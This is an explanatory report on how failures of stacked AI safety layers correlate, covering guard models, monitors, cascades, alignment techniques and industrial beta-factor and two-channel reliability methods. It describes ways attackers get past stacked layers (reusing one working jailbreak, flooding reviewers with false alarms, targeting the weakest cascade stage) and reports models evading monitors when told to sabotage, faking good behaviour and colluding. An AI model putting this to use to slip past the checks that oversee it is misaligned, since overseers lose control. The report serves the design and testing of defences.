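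When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the layers the same 800 adversarial prompts, two layers had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither blocked any prompts, so the model gave the same answers with either layer as with none. In total, four of the seven layers left the model's answer unchanged on almost every prompt. Comparing layers only with each other would have suggested a perfect shared blind spot, but comparing them with the unprotected model showed that they were doing almost nothing.

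Evaluators who have attacked each layer separately might estimate the stack's miss rate as the share of behaviours that got past every layer. For the six layers other than the guard model, this estimate was 47%, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked those six together, the miss rate was 57%. The strongest of the six missed 65% on its own, so stacking gave less than half of the expected improvement over that layer. The full stack of seven let through only about 2%, too few cases to test the estimate.

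The estimate for harmless prompts was also too optimistic.

| Harmless prompts refused by the seven-layer stack | Share of 100 |
|---|---|
| Prompts that at least one layer refused when tested alone | 60% |
| Expected if the layers' refusals were independent | 81% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 83% |

The first two rows show the usual benefit of overlapping false alarms under the OR rule. But the assembled stack also refused 23 prompts that no layer had refused on its own, because some layers change the instructions or the prompt and their combined changes caused new refusals. These extra refusals cancelled the benefit of the overlap, and correlations measured on separate layers could not have revealed them.

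Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a different kind of automated attacker, which had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. The second attacker did much better against the guard model, whose miss rate rose from 3% to 19%, but worse against every other layer. For example, the miss rate of an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse fell from 75% to 7%. A developer choosing only one layer would have picked a different one depending on which attacker was used in the test.

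Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend publishing any measure of diversity together with the attacker used to obtain it. They tested small models and relied on an automated grader, which sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, to decide which attacks had succeeded. Larger commercial stacks could behave differently.

### Why false alarms are more stable

Attackers choose which harmful requests to send, but they have little influence over what a toxicology student or a programmer asks. If two layers wrongly flag many of the same harmless requests this month, they will probably do so next month too. A developer can also keep measuring this overlap on ordinary traffic, which is much more common than attacks.

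False-alarm rates still depend on who is using the system. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 26% of a set of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. This increase did not involve an attacker, and a company that opens its product to biologists could see a similar one.

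Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. In the earlier example of limited review capacity, the improved screen flagged 2,090 requests a day, and reviewers with time for 2,000 read 86 of the 90 harmful ones. If an attacker adds 8,000 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, reviewers who pick at random will read only about 18 of the 90. Misses rise even though the attacker hasn't found a way past the screen. An attacker can also control how false alarms overlap, because planted instructions can make several monitors block the same legitimate payment, as Zanolini's payment checks showed.

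### Why cascades need only one successful evasion

Under the AND rule, a request gets through if any one layer misses it. The more the layers' misses overlap, the fewer requests get through, which makes a random search less likely to find one. But an attacker who already knows a request that works can reuse it regardless of the overlap.

Against an attacker who adapts, a cascade is only as strong as the stage that is easiest to evade. That may well be the first stage, which uses little compute, so testers should attack it separately.

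Attackers can also choose among competing AI models, since a refusal from one company's model doesn't stop someone from asking another's. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a given area. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), one that worked in every area tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, while finding one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so skilled attackers may do better. For harms that all three models could help with, someone with $100 would choose Grok, however independent the other models' safety layers are.

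## Do published defence-in-depth arguments for AI model correlation?

Most do not model correlation. Several of the nine documents compared below warn that layers may fail together, and OpenAI tries to prevent this. Only Dung and Mai's paper puts numbers on correlation, and those are for two hypothetical extremes. None of the nine explains, in its argument for layers, that the same correlation can increase one kind of error and reduce the other.

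Four questions help to test an argument for stacking layers. Is it explicit about whether the layers are assumed to be independent? Does it include a figure for their correlation? Does it cover false alarms as well as misses? Does it distinguish layers in an AND relation from layers in an OR relation?

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai illustrate the two extremes with ten techniques that fail either independently or always together. They then ask how much real alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system safe through its training or design, have in common.

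Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. RLAIF gets the ratings from another AI, which follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers use a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, which they hope will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

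Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

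Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven that could affect many techniques at once.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
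| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
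| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth. All three fit into the usual way of training language models and depend on feedback about the model's output. They are also among the techniques that need the fewest resources to adopt. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk.

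They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, while representation engineering still works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. They also recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which would cost so much that publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to develop them. They want more research on dangerous generalisation because it threatens six of the seven techniques.

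Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They think developers should proceed more cautiously if existing techniques' failures turn out to be highly correlated.

Some of these conclusions depend on entries that the paper contradicts elsewhere. The table above follows Dung and Mai's summary, which gives iterated amplification two failure modes. But their discussion also describes it as prone to deception and collusion, which would make four, compared with two for representation engineering, which costs much less. They call dangerous generalisation a key problem for representation engineering in one passage and imply in another that the technique avoids it. This matters for the pairing with debate, which is also prone to dangerous generalisation.

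Dung and Mai describe the analysis as highly exploratory. They published it in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same abstract and a title that differs by one word.

### From shared failure modes to a joint failure rate

A list of shared failure modes isn't enough to work out how often techniques fail together. That also depends on how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition.

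Suppose a condition has a 20% chance of arising. If it does, each technique has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If it doesn't, they all work. Overall, each technique fails 10% of the time, as in Dung and Mai's example.

| | All failures independent | One shared condition | Techniques always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two techniques all fail | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ten techniques all fail | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 |

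The last two columns could both describe ten techniques that share a single failure mode, yet the chance that all ten fail differs about five-hundredfold between the columns. Techniques that share no failure mode can also be correlated if the conditions that make them fail tend to occur together. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could make it more likely that models learn to fake good behaviour.

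Dung and Mai assume that harm occurs only if every technique fails, which is how misses work under the OR rule. They don't consider other rules or count false alarms. They do discuss the "safety tax", meaning what developers give up to make a system safe, but only as a reason developers might not use a technique. They don't ask how these losses add up across several techniques.

These techniques also differ from the layers around a deployed model because they shape the model instead of classifying each request. A technique may not work at all on some future system, and an evaluator can't test it on 1,000 future systems and count the failures. Estimates of how their failures overlap will therefore rely on judgement for longer than estimates for classifiers.

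Developers may also be unable to stack all seven techniques. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. A reserve method prevents harm only if someone notices in time that the current one is failing and the replacement then works. Both must happen, so the formula for ten simultaneous techniques doesn't apply.

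### What developers write about their own layers

Researchers advised making layers independent before anyone tried to measure whether they are. In 2023, Ee and colleagues recommended that AI developers adopt "multiple independent measures" for the most important kinds of safety work. They also wrote that defence in depth reduces "the risk that adverse events cause multiple defenses to simultaneously fail". Adding defences reduces that risk only if the new ones don't depend on the same thing as the existing ones. In their own Goldsboro example, most of the safety mechanisms depended on the same thing.

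OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The layers include safety training, monitoring after release and information security. OpenAI adds that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, which is a reason to expect some diversity. Its modest claim that stacking reduces the odds of an incident is probably right, since an extra layer helps if it catches something the others miss, but the page doesn't address how much it helps. It also isn't always true that every layer must fail, because OpenAI's two-tier monitor lets a dangerous text through if either tier misses it.

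The GPT-6 Astra system card is more specific. It states the aim of decorrelating safeguards and reports both kinds of error for the model's biology refusals. Unsafe answers to severe prompts fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI also tested the two tiers of its misuse monitor together, so the result includes the effect of any overlap between them.

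Four private companies tried to break the safeguards, and OpenAI gave their testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. If the later stages also ran on requests that an earlier stage had blocked, OpenAI could use these tests to count joint misses.

One of OpenAI's safeguards deliberately creates correlation between layers. The model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so a harmful account that the monitoring misses also gets a more permissive model.

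Suppose the monitoring misses 10% of harmful accounts, and all accounts send the same number of requests. The model answers 10% of harmful requests from the missed accounts but only 2% from the rest, where it uses a stricter setting. Its overall miss rate is 2.8%, and multiplying this by the monitoring's 10% gives a joint miss rate of 0.28%. The actual joint rate is 1%, because 10% of harmful requests come from missed accounts and the model answers 10% of those. Without the stricter setting, the model would answer 10% of harmful requests from every account, and the joint rate would still be 1%. The setting created a correlation and made the system safer, so a developer shouldn't treat lower correlation as a goal in itself.

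OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. This makes the case for monitoring misaligned behaviour harder, because the monitor is most needed when alignment has failed, and a misaligned model may try to hide what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These tests give a better estimate of how often monitors would miss misbehaviour after alignment has failed than tests on a model that isn't hiding anything. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

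OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, the company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. For a model with several safeguards, that probability depends on how often they all fail at once. The mitigations section lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but it contains no method for combining their failure rates.

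OpenAI also reports that after incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff are in an AND relation with the monitor, because a block requires both that the monitor flags the process and that staff don't clear the alert. They can therefore cause a miss by wrongly clearing an alert, but not by being too busy to respond, since the process then halts whether or not the alert was correct.

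Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind also explicitly appeals to defence in depth against misuse in a 2025 paper on its technical approach to AI safety.

### Anthropic's safeguards report and risk ratings

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is close to a full safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The layers include classifiers that block answers in real time, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and outside firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

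Anthropic asks whether the layers put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, rather than multiplying their failure rates. Part of its evidence comes from a public challenge to get past an earlier set of classifiers. Of 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average.

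Anthropic also warns in the report that its production classifiers may be less robust than the ones in the challenge, partly because they are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms.

Anthropic planned one measurement that bears directly on correlation, though it doesn't describe it that way. In its bug bounty systems, people try to get past the real-time classifiers, and Anthropic would test how well its later, more powerful classifiers identify the users who succeed. This would give the second layer's miss rate on cases that the first layer missed. For example, if the real-time classifiers miss 5% of harmful cases and the later ones miss 30% of those, both miss 1.5%. This calculation is exact whether or not the layers are independent. If the later classifiers miss 10% of all harmful cases, multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates would give only 0.5%, because that method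 assumes independence.

Anthropic's more recent risk reports give the overall result in words. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". An appendix to its February 2026 risk report lists several kinds of internal monitoring as separate items, including monitoring of Claude Code use, proposed code changes and security. A rating in words may be more honest than a made-up number, but it doesn't show readers how much overlap between the layers Anthropic has allowed for.

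Anthropic later revised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The original report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without classifiers that block biological content.

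Tests of the classifiers would not have revealed this problem, however carefully the testers measured overlap, because the missing safeguards are a common-cause failure outside the test set. If 1% of harmful requests arrive through a channel where every classifier is switched off, at least 1% get past all the classifiers, no matter how good or diverse they are.

### One strong layer or several weaker ones

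In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) states more plainly than most company documents that the value of defence in depth depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. If a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks share a power supply, one power cut disables them all. An intelligent attacker can also look for each layer's weakest point, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD would therefore sometimes prefer one very secure layer, and for a superhuman AI would prefer one strong, simple argument for safety to several vaguer ones.

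A commenter objected that safety engineers don't see this as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, because even a very good barrier can fail, so a second is worth having. OscarD replied that resources are limited, so developers do have to choose.

Correlation can decide that choice. Suppose a budget pays for either one layer that misses 2% of harmful cases or two that each miss 10%, combined under the OR rule. If the two layers err independently, they jointly miss 1%, so the pair is better. The joint miss rate reaches 2% at a phi of only 0.11:

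0.01 + phi × 0.09 = 0.02

Above that, the single strong layer has fewer misses. In Yang's study, phi was about 0.43 between the misses of two language-model judges and near zero between those of a rule set and a judge, so the better option would depend on which two layers are paired. The pair may also raise more false alarms, especially if the layers flag different harmless cases.

Defenders of stacking can reply that attackers, including AI systems, often don't know which safeguards surround a model and can't test them without risking detection. This makes it harder to find an input that defeats every layer. The reply is weaker if an attacker can practise undetected or obtains a jailbreak someone else has developed.

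*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also questions whether ordinary layers are enough. OpenAI's framework classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI believes ordinary defence in depth will be enough for High-level threats and probably for Critical ones, and he lists this among several fundamental disagreements.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a personal essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing their requests. An attacker needs only one success to beat refusals but has to escape notice on every query to avoid detection.

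This argument relies on independence between queries, not between layers. If a monitor notices each harmful query 10% of the time, an attacker who sends 50 queries escapes notice only about 0.5% of the time if detections are independent. But if the monitor notices every query from one attacker in ten and none from the others, 90% of attackers escape. An attacker who has found a writing style the monitor doesn't recognise is closer to the second case.

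Barak does consider harmless requests, using the example of a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones, which makes a simple refusal hard to justify. He suggests that detection can use a lower threshold than refusal because a flag takes investigators' time but doesn't make the model less useful. That works while investigators can keep up, but if false alarms fill their queue, dangerous cases may go unread.

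### Conjunctive and disjunctive models of catastrophe

The same mathematics appears in a dispute about the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster requires several conditions to hold together. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. As examples, the entry cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, which treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, and a 2022 piece by Nate Soares, which treats any one of several conditions as sufficient.

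Suppose there are six conditions, each with a probability of 50%.

| | Conditions independent | Conditions fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster requires all six | 1.6% | 50% |
| Disaster requires any one | 98.4% | 50% |

Two people could agree on all six probabilities and still put the risk at 1.6% and 98.4%, if one treats the disaster as conjunctive (all six conditions must hold) and the other as disjunctive (any one is enough). Correlation between the conditions brings their estimates closer together. The entry gives limits that hold whatever the correlation. A conjunctive disaster is no more likely than its least likely condition, and a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its most likely condition.

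People who use conjunctive models can avoid assuming independence by using conditional probabilities:

P(C₁ and C₂ and C₃) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × P(C₃ given C₁ and C₂)

Carlsmith accounts for correlation by giving each condition a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold, so no separate correlation term is needed. If the second condition has a probability of 50% overall but 90% when the first one holds, the estimator multiplies the first condition's probability by 90%.

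The estimates are hard to make because someone asked for the third probability has to imagine that the first two conditions have already come true and revise their other beliefs to match. If they don't, they may count the same reason for optimism at every step and get a product that is far too low.

Disjunctive models can use the same method. The chance of avoiding disaster is the chance of avoiding the first cause, times the chance of avoiding the second given that the first didn't happen, and so on. Listing many routes to disaster doesn't show that the total risk is high if one precaution would block most of them.

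OscarD mentions a three-part scheme for protecting humanity from extinction: preventing catastrophes, responding early to stop them from becoming global, and surviving those that do. The chance of extinction is again a product of conditional probabilities, because a response is needed only when prevention has failed. Suppose health authorities contain 90% of all outbreaks, but only half of those engineered to escape detection. If engineered outbreaks are also the most likely to get past prevention, the chance of containing an outbreak that prevention missed is closer to half.

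According to the EA Forum entry, both types of model are simplifications. A real disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. A pipeline with a cascade on one path and an independent classifier on the other combines its layers in the same way.

### The nine documents compared

The table gives the answers to the four questions for each document. The answers are based on the main sections on risks and safeguards for the longer company documents, and on the summary and recommendations for Ee and colleagues.

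| Document | States an independence assumption? | Puts a number on correlation? | Counts false alarms? | Separates AND from OR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ee and colleagues | Asks for "multiple independent measures" | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on its safety principles | No | No | No | No: "all of them would need to fail" |
| OpenAI's governance framework | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card | States an aim: "to decorrelate our safeguards" | No | Yes | Partly: describes the order of two tiers |
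| Anthropic's safeguards report | No | No | Yes, as a "target false positive rate" | Partly: separates blocking from later detection |
| Dung and Mai | Yes: "Assuming that these probabilities are independent" | Two extremes, none and full | No | No |
| OscarD | Yes: "very reliant on defenses being uncorrelated" | No | No | No |
| *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* | No | No | Partly, as a cost in resources | Partly: compares refusal with detection |
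| EA Forum entry | Not needed for its limits | No | No | Yes, for causes of disaster |

None of the nine documents both counts false alarms and discusses correlation more than briefly. They are a small sample of the writing on defence in depth for AI, so other arguments may do better.

Some recent work does model correlation between layers. Yang (2026), Zanolini (2026), and Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how layers fail together and reported results separately for harmful and harmless cases.

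### Is there a good reason for leaving correlation out?

Anthropic gives the clearest reason for avoiding numbers, explaining in its safeguards report that nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe by this route. That reason is persuasive for the total risk, which depends on how many people want to build such weapons and how capable they are. But a joint miss rate on a fixed set of test cases doesn't depend on either. A company that can measure each layer's miss rate can usually run the layers on the same cases and count how many get past all of them.

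A document can also help readers choose layers before anyone has measured a correlation. For example, it could explain that two classifiers should have different blind spots if each can block a request, while a screen and the classifier that confirms its flags should share theirs.

Lack of data is a better excuse for the older documents. In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work dedicated to shared failure modes among AI safety techniques. But the formulas had been available for decades in medical testing and software reliability, and developers could have collected the data from their own systems. The excuse is weaker still after the 2026 measurements, though these cover only a few kinds of layer.

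The commenter who answered OscarD offers another defence, that adding a barrier is a good idea whatever the correlation. This is right for misses under the OR rule, as long as the new layer doesn't interfere with the others. But it doesn't justify adding a layer that has to confirm another's flags. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second stage raised the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%, though it also produced far fewer false alarms. Even under the OR rule, each new layer costs money and may block harmless requests, so a developer needs some idea of how much protection it will add.

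The best reason for leaving correlation out of an argument is that the developer has tested the whole stack. If attackers face all the layers at once, the share of attempts that succeed already reflects any correlation between the layers' failures. OpenAI tests its safeguards end to end as well as individually. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on how long skilled testers take to get past all the safeguards, so it doesn't have to multiply the layers' miss rates.

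A test of the whole stack doesn't show which layers fail together, so it offers little guidance on what to add or replace. Rare failures are also hard to measure this way. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 1%. When the developer changes one layer, the old result may no longer apply.

Companies also have reasons to keep some of their analysis private. OpenAI's system card summarises a longer internal report on safeguards, which includes information that could help attackers, and Anthropic publishes its safeguards report with parts removed. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that an internal safety group reviews such reports and assesses the remaining risk before recommending whether to release a model. Either company may therefore have studied correlation in more detail than it has published. Both have good reason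 to withhold the prompts that defeat every layer, but much less reason to withhold the number of such prompts.

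## What would a safety argument that models correlation have to contain?

The argument would have to state how the layers' verdicts combine, how often the layers err together on harmful and on harmless cases, and what those rates depend on. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for oil platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors already write such arguments, and part of their method carries over to AI.

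### The beta factor

Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow, and each fails to close 1% of the time. Multiplying would give a joint failure rate of 0.01%. Engineers instead assume that some fraction of each valve's failures, the beta factor, comes from causes that disable both valves, such as a faulty batch of parts or a bad maintenance procedure. They treat the remaining failures as independent. For two valves with the same failure rate p,

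**P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

With a beta of 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the product. Nearly all of it comes from the common causes. When failures are rare, beta nearly equals phi, which is 0.099 here.

The oil industry long took its betas mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. To get better estimates, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). Their betas ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. Installations also differed a lot. For a given type of equipment, some had no common-cause failures while others had many.

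A default beta would work even less well for AI layers. In Yang's study, the misses of two language-model judges, Haiku and Opus, correspond to a beta of about 0.46, while the misses of Opus and the rule set correspond to a beta near zero.

### How many channels must agree?

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives three reasons to limit false alarms, which shut down a plant unnecessarily: they reduce production, restarting the plant gives people new chances to make mistakes, and operators who stop trusting a shutdown system may bypass it.

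An example in the refining magazine PTQ (2024) compares the usual arrangements but does not include common causes. The last two columns of the table add common causes, with a beta of 0.1 for both kinds of failure.

| Channels that must call for a shutdown | Fails when needed | Needless shutdowns per 1,000 years | Fails when needed (beta 0.1) | Needless shutdowns (beta 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
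| The only one | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 out of 2 (OR) | 0.013% | 20 | 0.11% | 19 |
| 2 out of 2 (AND) | 2% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1 |
| 2 out of 3 | 0.04% | 0.3 | 0.13% | 1.2 |

Common causes make the OR arrangement fail about eight times as often when it is needed, but slightly reduce its needless shutdowns. The effects are reversed for the AND arrangement. On its support pages, the functional-safety company exida explains this to a customer who was puzzled that raising beta lowered the calculated failure probability of four valves that all had to work.

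Common causes also change which arrangement looks best. Without them, a 2-out-of-3 arrangement fails three times as often as a 1-out-of-2. With a beta of 0.1, the 2-out-of-3 fails only about 1.2 times as often and still has about a fifteenth as many needless shutdowns, so a third channel may well be worth its cost.

The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns, but Ye finds that safety engineers often overlook this requirement. Ye also notes that needless shutdowns may need a different beta from dangerous failures. Similarly, AI layers need a separate phi for harmless cases.

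### What earns a layer credit

Many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each layer that could stop it. This is the multiplication argument with strict conditions. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a review of the method's misuse co-written by two of its originators, says that if the layers are not independent, analysts cannot use the method and must model the dependence with a fault tree or an event tree. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) adds that a layer must be able to prevent the accident on its own, cover the whole sequence of "detect – think – do", and have documents to prove all this.

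Whether a layer deserves credit in a safety argument can depend on what went wrong first. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives the example of overfilling a fuel tank. Three layers guard against it: an alarm that uses the tank's level gauge, an operator who checks the level independently, and a separate automatic cut-off. Each normally gets credit for stopping 90% of overfills, so if a worker connects the wrong tank, one overfill in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the gauge sticks, the alarm fails with it and gets no credit, so one in 100 gets through.

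Chambers then adds up the risk from five such starting events. An analyst who looked only at the worst one would conclude that the tank needed another layer with a failure rate of at most 1.7%, but the combined risk from all five lowers that limit to 0.46%.

Bridges and colleagues also insist that a layer's failure rate include everything that can disable it. Several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that the valves that can isolate them had been left closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite being tagged to stay open. Analysts must now assume a 10% failure rate for a relief valve that can be isolated this way, until a site's own audits or better equipment justify a lower one.

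These rules suit AI layers. A classifier's miss rate should include the traffic for which someone has switched it off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A developer should decide separately for each route to harm which layers to credit, because a falsified record disables every monitor that reads it but not the others. Bridges and colleagues don't let analysts count the same team of operators twice, and developers should be similarly wary of counting two judges that run on the same model.

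The numbers used for industrial plants don't carry over to AI safety layers. A broken valve usually stays broken until repaired, so scheduled tests can find the fault. A classifier may work on one prompt and fail on the next, and a routine check that it is running would not reveal this. The beta model also treats all failures outside the common causes as independent, although differences in prompt difficulty make those failures overlap too. Unlike valves, classifiers can also face an opponent who looks for the conditions in which they fail.

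### A complex layer and a simple one that may be perfect

A safety argument can multiply probabilities for two layers without assuming that the layers fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed the method from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Littlewood and colleagues report that its target was one failure in 10,000 demands and that the regulator accepted one in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

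Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B would never fail, however long it ran. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, the same for every demand. A's failure on one demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect.

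So, if we know both probabilities,

**P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)**

With two ordinary channels, the third step does not hold. A's failure suggests that the demand was difficult, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing B's failure rate with the probability that B has any fault.

The two channels may still share a mistake, such as a wrong idea of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of such a common fault:

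**P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)**

Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failures and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection, which gives about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that estimating the probabilities for A and B brings back some dependence, because an assessor's beliefs about them are linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the designers of both channels misunderstood the task.

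Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which a shared mistake defeated a good backup. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had failed to pass on its commands to the fuel pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule, which Littlewood and Rushby think was probably meant to avoid false alarms, turned an OR relation into an AND relation.

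Yang's rule set could not be the simple channel for an AI system if its task is to recognise harmful actions in general. It missed 13.4% of them, so it is certainly imperfect, and the bound is no better than A's own miss rate. A small verified program could be perfect at a narrower task, such as blocking every connection to an address that isn't on an approved list.

Suppose a general monitor misses 10% of an agent's attempts to send data out of the company. The developer puts the chance of a fault in the small program at 5%, and the chance that the rule itself is flawed at 1%, perhaps because an approved site accepts uploads from anyone. The joint miss rate is then at most 1% + 10% × 5%, or 1.5%. If an attacker can always evade the monitor, the bound rises only to 6%, because no choice of inputs makes a perfect program fail. But the 6% reflects the developer's uncertainty about the program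 and the rule, not the share of attempts that would succeed. If there is a fault and the attacker finds it, every attempt may succeed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reaches a similar view of AI systems that write and test software. Fixed programs and formal proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover, and checks against a specification can't catch a mistake in the specification itself. Most of what AI companies want to stop, such as help with a biological weapon, has no precise specification. Even where one exists, the program may cause false alarms. The program in the example would block every legitimate connection to a new address.

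### What to measure

For all other layers, the developer has to count errors. Every layer should judge every test case, even those another layer would have blocked, and the developer should record the results for harmful and harmless cases in separate tables. The developer can then take B's miss rate on the harmful cases that A missed and divide it by B's miss rate on all harmful cases. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind, where 1 means independence. In the invented test of layers A and B, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4.

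Each table also needs a breakdown by type of case, such as language, subject or kind of action. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a measured failure rate holds only for the environment where the system was tested. The breakdown lets a developer whose users change at least reweight the results.

The developer should record which version of each model gave each verdict. When Yang requested verdicts from Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was a field in the call's record. The older version had judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between the collections could have been due to the difference between models.

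The last step is to test the assembled stack, because layers can change one another's inputs and a blocked agent may try another route.

### What a cascade's logs leave out

A cascade's ordinary logs lack some of the cases developers need for these tables. Suppose the invented layers A and B run as a cascade on the same 1,000 harmful cases. A flags 900, of which B confirms 840 and releases 60. B never receives the 100 cases that A missed, and it might have missed anywhere from none to all of them. B's solo miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 16%, and phi anywhere from −0.08 to 0.76.

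In practice, nobody could tell from the log that there were 100 such cases, because nobody checks what A let through. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same gap in medicine. If only patients who test positive on at least one of two tests get a definitive diagnosis, two of the eight cells in the table of results stay empty, and researchers can't directly estimate the share of negative results that were correct.

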